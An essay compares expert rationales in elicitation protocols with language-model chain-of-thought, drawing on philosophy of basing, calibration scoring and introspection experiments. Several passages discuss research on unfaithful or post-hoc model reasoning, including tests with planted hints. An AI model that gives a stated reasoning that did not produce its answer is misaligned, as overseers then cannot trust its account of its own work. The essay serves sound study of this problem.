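# Whether stated reasoning shows how a belief was formed, in expert elicitation and in language models

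## What a stated reason can be evidence of

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining experts' judgements about uncertain quantities, usually as probabilities or ranges. Governments and companies use it when they need a number that they can't get from the data. Many such procedures also ask each expert for a rationale, the written reasons for the judgement. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out similar-looking intermediate reasoning before answering a hard question. Researchers call this reasoning the model's chain of thought. Readers tend to take both texts as records of how the conclusion was reached. They may be wrong, because a person or a model can reach a conclusion one way and then write other reasons that fit it.

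An engineer on a panel, asked for the chance that a new pumping station will open late, might write "20%, because of the base rate", meaning that about one in five comparable stations opened late. A language model asked for the number of days between two dates might write ten steps of calendar arithmetic before answering.

A reader might use either text as evidence that the conclusion is true. If one in five comparable stations did open late, 20% is a sensible figure whoever proposes it, and someone who checks the ten steps and finds no mistake can rely on the answer however the model reached it. The texts are also evidence of what the engineer and the model assume, such as that this station belongs in a group with those others, or that the count of days includes the first one. They are some evidence of competence, since people who don't know what a base rate is seldom write about one correctly.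 They may also be evidence of how the engineer reached 20% and how the model reached its answer. The other uses are little help with this one, because a text can be a good argument for a conclusion without showing how the engineer or the model reached it.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had a language model tune software, stating in each round what it expected to change and why. When it adjusted compiler settings to make programs run faster, 72% of its interventions helped, but only 41% of its stated hypotheses matched the measured changes. On one program, the model attributed a speed-up to fewer cache misses, although the miss rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18% throughout. When it adjusted settings for training neural networks, the pattern reversed, with 60% of interventions helping and 90% of hypotheses matching. The study covers only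 two domains, and Chacón Sartori allows an error of 10 to 15 points on the individual rates. It is decent evidence that skill at a task and skill at explaining the task can differ. But it measures whether the model was right about compilers and neural networks, not whether it accurately reported why it chose each change. A model could be wrong about why a program sped up and still report accurately that it chose the change because it expected fewer cache misses.

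### The basing relation

Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone actually holds it. They need the concept because a person can have a good reason for a belief but hold it for a different reason. Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, describes two students, Anna and Barry, who both have excellent marks and both believe they will get an A. Anna believes it because of her marks, while Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, offer a case closer to the engineer's. Sam has seen a reliable forecast giving a 95% chance of rain, but she doesn't trust forecasts. She believes it will rain because she woke up feeling sure of it. Barry and Sam could each write an excellent rationale from the evidence they have, but it would misstate why they hold their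 beliefs.

Something can also explain a belief without being the believer's reason for it. *Epistemic Reasons II* describes a woman whose brain lesion causes groundless beliefs to pop into her head. The lesion is a reason why she has these beliefs, but she has no reason of her own for them. An expert's fatigue, or the order of the questions on a form, could explain the probability they give in the same way.

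The most common account of what makes a reason someone's own is causal. On this account, the engineer bases her 20% estimate on the base rate if her belief about the base rate either produced the estimate or sustains it. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares a sustaining belief to a rope that holds up a hanging plant. The distinction matters because a belief can seem justified even when its original cause no longer sustains it, as with most people's belief that tigers are native to Asia, which they cannot remember learning.

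A long-standing problem for causal accounts is that a belief can have causes that are not the person's reasons for it. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, someone sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief but was not his reason for it. Kevin McCain responds by counting only direct causes. Ye instead proposes that a reason must cause the belief, and must do so because the person takes it to support the belief.

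The more famous problem is a case that Keith Lehrer published in 1971. All the available evidence indicates that a man committed seven of eight murders, and everyone, including his lawyer, believes he committed the eighth too. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and when they indicate that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, he comes to believe it. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a very complicated line of reasoning that establishes his client's innocence of that murder, and he recognises that it does. But the crimes were so horrible that he, like everyone else, badly wants to think that the killer of all eight victims has been found. The reasoning alone could never have overcome that wish, so his belief still depends on his faith in the cards.

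Lehrer thought that the reasoning still gives the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing because, if the lawyer holds his belief solely because of the cards, it seems wrong to say that he knows, or even that his belief is justified. The case is useful here because the lawyer, if asked for a rationale, would write out the complicated line of reasoning. It would be correct and he would sincerely endorse every step, but none of it would have helped change his mind.

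Marshall Swain tried to keep both the causal idea and Lehrer's verdict by adding a counterfactual condition. On his account, a belief also rests on a reason that would have caused it if the actual causes had been absent and the person had still held the belief. If the lawyer still believed in his client's innocence without the cards, his wish to see the man guilty could not have been operating, since it would have blocked the belief. The line of reasoning would then have caused the belief, so Swain counts it among the lawyer's reasons. Joseph Tolliver replied with the case of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period from that. He argued that Swain's test gets the order backwards, because it implies that her belief about the length rests on her belief about the period.

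Doxastic accounts (from the Greek for "belief") drop the causal requirement. They require instead that the person believe the reason is a good one for the conclusion, and Lehrer's lawyer plainly does. The simplest version counts too many beliefs as based on a given reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cult member whose leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. He accepts this, but it would be odd to say that all his other beliefs are now based on his belief in God.

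Bondy and Carter defend a stricter version, which requires the person to take her belief in the premises to support her belief in the conclusion. They argue that someone who does this has drawn an inference, and that drawing an inference is enough for basing. In their simplified variant of Lehrer's story, a lawyer has reasoned carefully through the evidence, sees that it is good, and would let it influence her belief if she could, but brain scientists have made it causally inert in her. They ask why the inertness should matter if her inference is otherwise normal. They don't claim that the lawyer in either story has knowledge, because Lehrer's lawyer could so easily have drawn a different card.

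Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists two further approaches. On a dispositional account, a reason is the basis of a belief if the person would revise or abandon the belief on losing that reason. The other approach appeals to what she would say if someone asked her to defend the belief. This second approach makes written reasons close to being the basis by definition, which leaves little for anyone studying rationales to investigate.

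### Reasons found afterwards

Suppose the engineer settles on 20% by feel on Monday. On Tuesday she looks up the record, finds that one comparable station in five opened late, and writes down that base rate as her reason. Does she base her estimate on that rate?

If a belief can be based only on what first caused it, she does not base her estimate on the record. If it can also be based on what now sustains it, she may, and we could test this by telling her on Wednesday that the true base rate is one in two and watching whether her estimate moves. Swain would ask whether the base rate would have produced the 20% without the feeling. On a doxastic account, she bases the estimate on the record as soon as she takes the record to support it. Ye's causal account also lets a person form a belief first and base it on a reason later, provided that the reason comes to sustain the belief.

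These philosophers can agree about what happened on Monday and Tuesday. They disagree about what makes a reason hers, which matters a great deal if the question is whether she is entitled to her 20%. How she reached that estimate is a narrower, causal question. Bondy and Carter hold that the lawyer bases his belief on the evidence, but they accept that the cards produced it. So a reason found on Tuesday may be a good basis for keeping her estimate and still be a false account of how she reached it on Monday.

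### How a language model writes its reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This process produces both the chain of thought and the answer. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes an early method of getting a model to write out steps, which is to put a few worked examples that show every step before the user's question. The model continues in the same style, and its answers improve. The paper advises caution about calling this reasoning in the proper sense. A reasoning model does not need the examples because its developers have trained it to write a long chain of thought before it answers. They do this largely through reinforcement learning, which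 makes outputs that earn a reward more likely.

In the notation of Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a model $M$ receives a question $x$ and generates a chain of thought $c$, then an answer $\hat{y}$:

$$c \sim M(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim M(\cdot \mid x, c)$$

The question $x$ appears in both expressions, so the model still has it, along with the written steps, when it writes its answer. Neither the set-up nor training forces the model to use the steps. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* that developers reward a correct final answer whether or not it depended on the written steps.

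For comparing models with experts, it is enough to define a model's belief as a stable disposition to give the same answer, or nearly the same probability, across repeated runs and rewordings of a question. This definition makes no claim about minds. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) similarly treats belief as a quantitative, functional variable, and Chacón Sartori applies terms like "grounded" to a model's outputs on functional criteria alone. Stronger readings of "belief" are contentious. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) considers the argument that models must have degrees of belief because these best explain abilities such as spatial reasoning, but doubts it because a grasp of statistical patterns in language might explain the same abilities.

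On the dispositional reading, causal and counterfactual accounts of basing apply to models fairly easily, because an experimenter can change a reason in the text and see whether the answer changes. Doxastic accounts apply poorly because they require the model to have an attitude towards its own reasons. If the model writes that a reason is good, that isn't independent evidence of such an attitude, since the same process produced both the reason and the endorsement.

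### Post-hoc rationalisation and other failures

Post-hoc rationalisation means giving reasons for a conclusion that were not what produced it. Technical definitions vary. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes it as steps that a model constructs retroactively to justify a predetermined answer. Liu and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc when the model did not need it, having settled on its answer before the chain of thought, or early in it, and worked back from there to the argument. Reasoning that a model did not need to write can still be accurate, since the model might have worked through the same steps internally. Reasons written after a conclusion can also be true, just as a witness statement can be true although it is written after the event.

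It helps to separate three things that can go wrong.

*The account is incomplete.* The engineer did use the base rate, but she also raised her estimate from 15% because a colleague had mentioned 25%. She writes only about the base rate, so her account is true but leaves out the colleague's influence. Zaman and Srivastava argue that much of what researchers report as unfaithful reasoning in models is incomplete in this way. A model's computation is spread across a very large network, and any short description in prose must leave most of it out. This is a fair point about omissions in general, but it is less reassuring when the missing item decided the answer. That is the case in tests where an experimenter plants a hint in the question and looks only at the answers it changed, such as those that Young (2026) ran on 12 reasoning models in *Lie to Me*.

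*The account is invented.* The engineer went by feel but cites a base rate that had no influence on her. She need not be lying. Neurologists use the word "confabulation" for the sincere, coherent but false explanations that some patients with brain lesions give of their own behaviour. The best-known evidence that healthy people do something similar is Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers explaining their choice of stockings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts in *Introspection* (2010). A model might likewise cite a rule of arithmetic in its chain of thought when its answer came from a memorised example.

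*The text has no effect.* *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this failure by the path that influence takes from the prompt $P$ to the answer $A$. In faithful reasoning, influence runs through the chain of thought $C$, $P \rightarrow C \rightarrow A$. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer directly, $P \rightarrow A$, and the chain of thought may look sensible, and even agree with the answer, without having helped to produce it.

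When a written rationale has no effect on the answer, this means something different for people and for models. The engineer writes her rationale after she has her number, so the writing did not produce the number, but it can still accurately describe how she reached it. With a reasoning model, the hope is that the written steps are all or much of the reasoning that produces the answer. If the text has no effect on the answer, that hope is wrong, even if every step is correct. A text may also be incomplete and still affect the answer. Zaman and Srivastava report that chains of thought which never mention a planted hint can still carry part of its influence to the answer.

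### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard vocabulary for judging explanations of a model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either without the other, and the paper treats one that is plausible but unfaithful as the worst case. For example, a judge might read a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, find the accompanying explanation persuasive, and take it for the program's real grounds. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), explicitly treats plausibility as independent of whether the model was right.

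Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the definitions that people should not grade faithfulness by reading explanations, because a reader who could tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. People who grade explanations this way are judging plausibility. Usefulness is also a poor test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because they would learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, but the highlighting would not show how the system reached any of its answers.

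They also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable. An explanation simplifies the process it explains, so it will depart from that process somewhere, and a determined critic will find where. They therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. Six years later, researchers still use the definitions but have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that the results can vary from one task or model to the next.

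The same terms apply to the engineer. Her colleagues on the panel can judge whether "because of the base rate" is a convincing reason for 20%, but they can't tell from reading it whether she actually used the base rate.

### How far a rationale should move a reader

How much, then, should the engineer's sentence shift anyone's opinion about how she reached her figure? That depends on how often people who did use a base rate write such a sentence, compared with how often people who did not use one write it anyway. The ratio of those two frequencies is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies it by the odds the reader started with:

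$$\frac{P(\text{used} \mid \text{wrote})}{P(\text{by feel} \mid \text{wrote})} = \frac{P(\text{used})}{P(\text{by feel})} \times \frac{P(\text{wrote} \mid \text{used})}{P(\text{wrote} \mid \text{by feel})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of experts who used a base rate would write a base-rate rationale, and so would 60% of those who judged by feel, because they know that citing a base rate is respectable. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If a reader initially thought there was a 50% chance that an expert used a base rate, reading the rationale raises that chance to 60%, because among 100 experts of each kind, 150 would write the rationale and 90 of those would have used a base rate.

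In this example, a missing rationale is stronger evidence than a stated one. Ten of the experts who used a base rate fail to mention it, compared with forty of those who went by feel, so the probability that an expert used a base rate falls from 50% to 20% if the expert doesn't mention one. This holds only because experts who use the base rate nearly always mention it here. When people or models seldom report an influence even though it affects them, their failure to mention it is very weak evidence that it had no effect.

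However persuasive a rationale is, it raises the likelihood ratio only if people who went by feel would have had trouble writing it, and somebody who already has 20% in mind can usually find a reference class that yields about 20%. Extra supporting detail also helps less than it appears to. Two independent signals with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise the reader's probability to 69%, but an expert who has found one fact to fit her number will probably find another, so the two are not independent.

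The result depends most on the 60%, the share of people judging by feel who would still cite a base rate. If that share were only 5%, the engineer's sentence would raise the reader's probability from 50% to about 95%. If the panel's form has a box marked "base rate" and 88% of those judging by feel fill it in, the sentence raises the probability only to 51%. Nobody can estimate this share from the rationales alone, however many they collect. Estimating it requires cases in which someone knows what produced the judgement from a source other than the author's account.

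## How expert elicitation protocols record rationales

Elicitation panels produce many rationales but seldom provide separate evidence of what produced the judgements. Manuals and reviews of elicitation can still show when an expert writes her reasons, who reads them and whether they can change the panel's answer, though they are better evidence of what organisers ought to do than of what they do. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 25 company submissions to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on treatments for the health service in England. Companies had used some form of expert elicitation in 23, but only four appraisals included specific detail on the method.

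Panel members usually give several numbers for each quantity. An expert asked what share of a region's pumping stations will open late might give 10% as her 5th percentile, 20% as her median and 35% as her 95th percentile. This means she thinks there is a 90% chance the true share lies between 10% and 35%. The organisers fit a probability distribution to her numbers. If they need a single answer from the panel, they either get the experts to agree on one distribution or combine the individual distributions mathematically.

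### Five protocols

In the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF), each expert first gives estimates and reasons privately to a facilitator (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021, *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*). The facilitator then brings the experts together, explores why they differ and tries to get them to agree. If they can't, they consider how a rational impartial observer would describe the group's views. The experts hear each other's reasons, which can change the result by persuading someone. But SHELF produces one final distribution for the group, with no second round of individual estimates, so the organisers can't tell from the numbers who changed their mind.

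Experts on a Delphi panel answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again, without debating each other. Soares and colleagues describe a panel that used the European Food Safety Authority's modified version of this method. Three melanoma specialists estimated how often a type of advanced melanoma would spread in particular ways. Each gave estimates and reasons, read the others' anonymised responses, and then revised. The organisers averaged the second-round distributions, so the reasons could affect the result only by changing what a specialist entered in that round. A specialist might also change her estimates simply because the others disagreed with her, which is why some experimenters have compared Delphi panels that exchange reasons with panels that exchange only numbers.

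IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert privately gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess, her confidence that the truth lies within the range, and her reasons. A facilitator then leads a discussion of the estimates and reasons, and each expert privately estimates again. The organisers average the second estimates, sometimes giving some experts more weight. Since IDEA keeps both sets of individual estimates, anyone can see who changed their estimates and by how much. Hanea and colleagues report that in a few IDEA datasets, experts stayed close to their first estimates and adjusted only if they heard good reasons to. That could mean that reasons change estimates, but it could also mean that people defend a number once they have written it down. The repliCATS project, whose panels used IDEA to judge whether published findings would replicate, also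 kept the written reasons, so researchers could later test whether those reasons predict accuracy.

The Medical Research Council (MRC) reference protocol comes from Bojke, Soares and colleagues, in *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making*. Experts give their estimates individually, see them as a graph and may revise them. The organisers collect the reasons after the elicitation, for analysts and reviewers to read. They then take an equally weighted average of the experts' distributions, known as a linear pool:

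$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i F_i(x)$$

Here $F_i(x)$ is expert $i$'s probability that the quantity is no greater than $x$, and each weight $w_i$ is $1/n$ for a panel of $n$ experts. Bojke and colleagues acknowledge that mathematical pooling cannot use the reasons quantitatively. They suggest that organisers working remotely could draw out reasons with prompts such as multiple-choice questions. Experts would probably fill in more of the form, but it would also be easier for someone who relied on intuition to tick a respectable reason.

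Roger Cooke's classical model uses the same formula with unequal weights. Each expert gives percentiles individually. The organisers ask for reasons, which the experts don't discuss with each other, and typically report them alongside the results. The weights come from how well each expert does on test questions, so the reasons have no effect on the final distribution.

Another method, by Kaplan, asks experts to discuss only the evidence, without giving numbers. A facilitator then proposes a distribution that fits the evidence, and the group discusses it until everyone accepts it. This puts the reasons on record before the number, but an expert can still start with a number in mind and mention only the evidence that favours it.

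### What the reasons are for

Bojke and colleagues reviewed 16 elicitation guidelines, five general and 11 written for particular fields, such as food safety and nuclear regulation. Fifteen recommend that organisers collect rationales, and one, by Meyer and Booker, leaves it optional. That is unusually strong agreement for this literature, but the review found little empirical evidence for most of the guidelines' recommendations. Each purpose it lists for rationales comes from only one to three guidelines.

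One purpose of recording rationales is to help analysts and decision makers understand what an answer is based on. That could mean the evidence that supports the answer, which an expert can supply whether or not she used it. It could also mean how she reached the answer, in which case the rationale has to be an accurate record of her reasoning. Bojke and colleagues seem to want the second, since they describe rationales as data on how experts "formulated their judgements".

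Protocols also record rationales to check that an expert's answers are consistent with each other. In a trial of the MRC protocol, four general practitioners estimated what percentage of patients with a wrong asthma diagnosis would return to the doctor within certain periods. The researchers expected higher figures for children than for adults, because parents worry. For patients with severe symptoms and a false diagnosis of asthma, one doctor estimated that 5% to 25% of adults would return within 12 months, but only 5% to 10% of children. The doctor explained that children are easier to diagnose at an early stage. This explanation resolves the apparent inconsistency equally well whether it led to the lower figure or came to mind afterwards. An expert who is good at fitting reasons to numbers will therefore pass consistency checks more easily.

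Rationales also record assumptions and help with peer review, and neither use depends much on how the expert arrived at the number. In the same trial, one doctor reported using as a guide that 85% of patients with asthma on their records return for an annual check-up. A reviewer could object that invitations to the check-up would go to patients wrongly diagnosed with asthma but not to those with undiagnosed asthma. The objection is worth making even if the doctor thought of the 85% only after choosing a range.

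The guideline by Choy and colleagues adds that collecting rationales may limit bias. For that to work, having to give reasons must change the estimate. An expert could write a rationale that misdescribes her earlier thinking but still notice a mistake while writing it and correct her number. Reasons she writes after her estimates are final come too late for this. Experiments on accountability have tested the related idea that people judge differently if they know beforehand that they must justify themselves.

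An accurate record of how an expert formed an estimate matters most when an analyst later updates it. Suppose the engineer wrote "20%, because of the base rate", and corrected data then show that half of comparable stations opened late. If she based her estimate on the base rate, the analyst can discard the 20% and start again from 50%. If she judged by feel from years of visiting building sites, her 20% may contain information that the data lack. The analyst should then give it some weight, but her stated rationale would lead the analyst to discard it.

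### What makes an elicitation valid

Guideline writers agree much less about how to tell whether an elicitation has worked. Bojke and colleagues found that four of the 16 guidelines do not discuss how to ensure valid results, and the other 12 define validity in several ways. By one definition, an elicitation is valid if it captures what the experts believe, even if they are wrong. By others, the numbers must match reality, obey the laws of probability or be consistent with each other. Some agencies treat an elicitation as valid if it has gone through peer review.

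The same panel can meet one of these definitions and fail another. If the engineer sincerely believes 20% and the true long-run frequency is 50%, the elicitation captured her belief but the estimate was inaccurate, and a careful peer reviewer might still approve it. None of the definitions requires her to describe correctly how she reached the 20%.

Even the definition that concerns the expert's belief is hard to apply. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2022), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, note that analysts often cannot observe what experts believe, so it is hard to judge how well a method captures it. In the asthma trial, the researchers asked the doctors whether their answers reflected their own views and uncertainty. Three said yes and one was not sure. Asking this helps find people who misunderstood the form, but it only compares one self-report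 with another.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Cooke's alternative is to test the experts with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn but the experts do not know. For a panel forecasting rates of antibiotic resistance, Colson and colleagues used ten seed questions about the same rates in earlier periods. The method assumes that performance on the seeds predicts performance on the questions the organisers need answered. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, therefore advise using the same format for both kinds of question and choosing seeds that require more than factual recall.

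The calibration score measures whether an expert's percentiles mean what they should. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall below her 5th percentile, 45% between that and her median, 45% between her median and her 95th percentile, and 5% above it. Call these expected shares $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$, and call the shares actually observed over $M$ seed questions $s$. The mismatch between them is

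$$I(s,p) = \sum_{l=1}^{4} s_l \ln\frac{s_l}{p_l}$$

If her percentiles are right and the questions are independent, $2M \times I(s,p)$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Her calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. A high score means the results give little reason to doubt her percentiles.

Suppose the engineer answers ten seed questions, and 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values fall in her four intervals. Her score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions, because a perfect match to the expected counts would require half a true value below her 5th percentile. A colleague gives narrower ranges, and 2, 3, 2 and 3 of the true values fall in his intervals. Half of the true values lie outside his ranges, which should have contained nine in ten, and his score is about 0.014.

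Small differences in this calibration score mean little. Hanea and Nane compare two experts whose answers differed only in four medians. One expert's four medians exactly matched the true values, yet that expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the formula counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the interval below it. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above a threshold, often 0.05, as good calibration. In their data, 73% of 322 experts scored below 0.05.

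An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score. It compares her distribution with a background distribution, usually one spread evenly over the plausible range. If $r_l$ is the fraction of that range in interval $l$, her information score on one question is $\sum_l p_l \ln(p_l/r_l)$. For a quantity between 0% and 100%, percentile values of 10%, 40% and 80% score about 0.13, while values of 10%, 20% and 30% score about 1.19.

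In the standard version, an expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her average information score. If the engineer averages 0.13 on information and her colleague averages 1.19, her product is about 0.108 and his is about 0.017. She therefore gets 87% of the weight, although his answers look far more precise. If the organisers also exclude anyone whose calibration score is below 0.05, she gets all the weight.

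Neither score uses the rationale. The engineer could leave hers blank or copy it from someone else and still keep her 87%. Some guidelines let analysts set weights by judging the experts' rationales or qualifications, but then an expert can get a higher weight by writing persuasively. Hanea and colleagues advise against basing weights on anything except past performance on similar tasks.

Seed questions check the experts' numbers against answers known independently of the experts. None of the five protocols includes a comparable test of the experts' reasons, which would require judgements for which the organisers already knew what had influenced the expert.

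### How reasons can improve a combined estimate

Averaging estimates ignores the reasons behind them, but those reasons can help in combining the estimates. *Tell Me Why* (2025) models this formally, starting from the premise that people often draw on overlapping evidence and that their probabilities alone do not show how much of it they share. In the model, a rationale states the evidence a person has, so others can separate what is new to them from what they already knew.

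Suppose two experts start with even odds that a station will open late, and each reports 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If they relied on the same engineering survey, the panel has only one piece of evidence, so the combined answer should still be 80%. If each relied on a different, independent survey, then each survey multiplied the odds by four, and the combined odds should be 16 to 1, or about 94%. A linear pool gives 80% in both cases.

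More generally, let $O_0$ be the starting odds, and let $L_S$ be the factor by which the shared evidence multiplies them. If the evidence that only one expert has is independent of the rest, and the experts report odds $O_A$ and $O_B$, the correct combined odds are

$$O = \frac{O_A \times O_B}{O_0 \times L_S}$$

Dividing by $O_0 \times L_S$ keeps the starting odds and the shared evidence from being counted twice. The two reports give $O_A$ and $O_B$, but someone has to work out $L_S$ from the experts' stated reasons.

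For this purpose, the rationale has to identify the evidence correctly. If the engineer mentions a survey that nobody else has seen, the panel can read it and learn from it even if she found it after settling on her number. *Tell Me Why* also proposes a mechanism in which honest reporting of beliefs and rationales is an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by being dishonest if the others are honest. Honesty here concerns the evidence an expert has, so she doesn't have to report the order in which she thought of things.

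The formula assumes that people combine their evidence as Bayes' rule requires, so that each reported probability already reflects everything in the rationale. That assumption fails if an expert judged by feel and cited the survey afterwards. The formula would then remove the survey's influence from a probability the survey had never affected. Analysts can avoid this error by working out a new probability from the evidence, but they then lose any useful information in her intuitive judgment.

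### One entry from first estimate to final report

Suppose the engineer joins four colleagues on an IDEA panel to estimate the chance that the new pumping station will open late. At each stage, she or someone else could come up with reasons to support an existing estimate.

The organisers send the expert a file of background evidence, which shows that one in five comparable stations opened late. For her first estimate, she enters 10% as her lowest value, 35% as her highest and 20% as her best guess, then writes "base rate" in the box for reasons. She may have thought of 20% as soon as she read the question, in which case she could have found that reason in the file within a minute. The form does not record whether she thought of the number or the reason first.

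During the consistency check, the facilitator notices that the expert has also given a 25% chance that the mains electricity connection will be late, and asks how the station could be less likely to be late than its power supply. The expert replies that she was assuming a temporary generator, and the facilitator adds this to her entry as an assumption. She may have had the generator in mind from the start, or she may have thought of it to answer the question.

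During the discussion, one colleague mentions a dispute between the contractor and a supplier, and another asks the engineer to defend her 20% estimate. She thinks of two new arguments for it and adds them to her notes. They may be good arguments, but they played no part in her first estimate.

In her second estimate, she raises her best guess from 20% to 28% and writes "contractor dispute". The dispute may have persuaded her. Or she may have moved because three of the other four panellists had said 30% or more, and then picked the dispute as the most presentable reason. The two estimates would be the same either way, so they don't show why she moved.

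The panel's second estimates of the risk are 12%, 28%, 30%, 35% and 40%. The analyst averages them to get 29%, which nobody on the panel had given. Tredger and colleagues, in one of the 16 guidelines, warn that combining judgements can produce a result that no one believes. After reading the five rationales, the analyst writes that the panel put the risk at 29% because the contractor dispute makes this station riskier than the base rate suggests. But the panellist who said 12% thought the dispute was irrelevant, and the 29% came from averaging, so the analyst's explanation can't be a record of how anyone reached that figure.

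## Experiments on people whose real influences were known

The records of an IDEA panel don't show whether the engineer found her reason before or after her number, because nobody controlled what influenced her. Psychologists avoid this problem by supplying the influence themselves. They might show a cue to a random half of their subjects. If the two halves then give different answers on average, the cue caused the difference, whatever the subjects believe. The experimenters also ask for reasons and check whether anyone mentions the cue. Researchers who plant cues in questions to language models use the same design.

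### Stockings, detergents and anchors

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reported the best-known of these experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nisbett and Wilson discovered this effect by accident while trying, unsuccessfully, to influence people through the smell of the garments. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly.

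In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pairs made the students more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected answer doubled from 10% to 20%. They explained their choice by saying that Tide is the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all the students could remember them.

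The doubling also means that about half of the students who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway, and for them "My mother uses Tide" may have been an accurate explanation. Similarly, some people would have picked the right-most pair of stockings by chance. These experiments show that some of the explanations in a group left out something important, but they can't show which ones.

When Nisbett and Wilson asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. For each word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of how many had been influenced. The result ranged from 0% to 244%, so for some words far more students reported being influenced than probably were.

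People also credited things that had no detectable effect. In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies lacked a passage about the baby's messy crib. Removing it made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the scene's impact.

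The result closest to an elicitation panel comes from an unpublished study by Borgida, Nisbett and Tversky. They asked 60 students to estimate how students at their university had behaved, on average, in three experiments. Some first learned how one person, supposedly picked at random, had behaved. This was an anchor, a starting point that can pull an estimate towards it. It strongly affected the estimates for some experiments and had no effect for others, but the students reported relying on it moderately for every experiment. If the engineer hears a colleague say 25% and later writes that she "took it into account a little", her statement may be equally uninformative about how much it influenced her.

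### Explaining ourselves as we explain others

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked why they did something, they seldom answer by remembering how they came to do it, and instead consider what would plausibly make someone do it. Most people share theories about this, often from their culture. Under these theories, the knit of a stocking is a plausible reason to like it, but its place on a table isn't. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

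If this is right, people's explanations will be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and is the kind of thing they expect. An outsider given a short description of the situation should explain the judgement as accurately as the person who made it. Privileged access is knowledge of one's own states that an observer with the same outside information would lack. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people have it for the causes of their judgements, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they thought people could know their own attitudes and sensations with near certainty. On their view, the engineer knows that she believes 20%, but may be no better than a colleague at explaining why.

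They cite an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tested this. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each of the five factors had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the file predicted how such factors would affect their own judgments.

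The table gives the correlations, where 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers and the observers were both right about what affected the readers' ratings of intelligence, and the observers' predictions correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. Two groups who are both right will agree however they reached their answers, so this agreement doesn't show that the readers used a shared theory. The other three ratings are better evidence that they did, because there the readers were mostly wrong in the same way as the observers, who had never seen the file.

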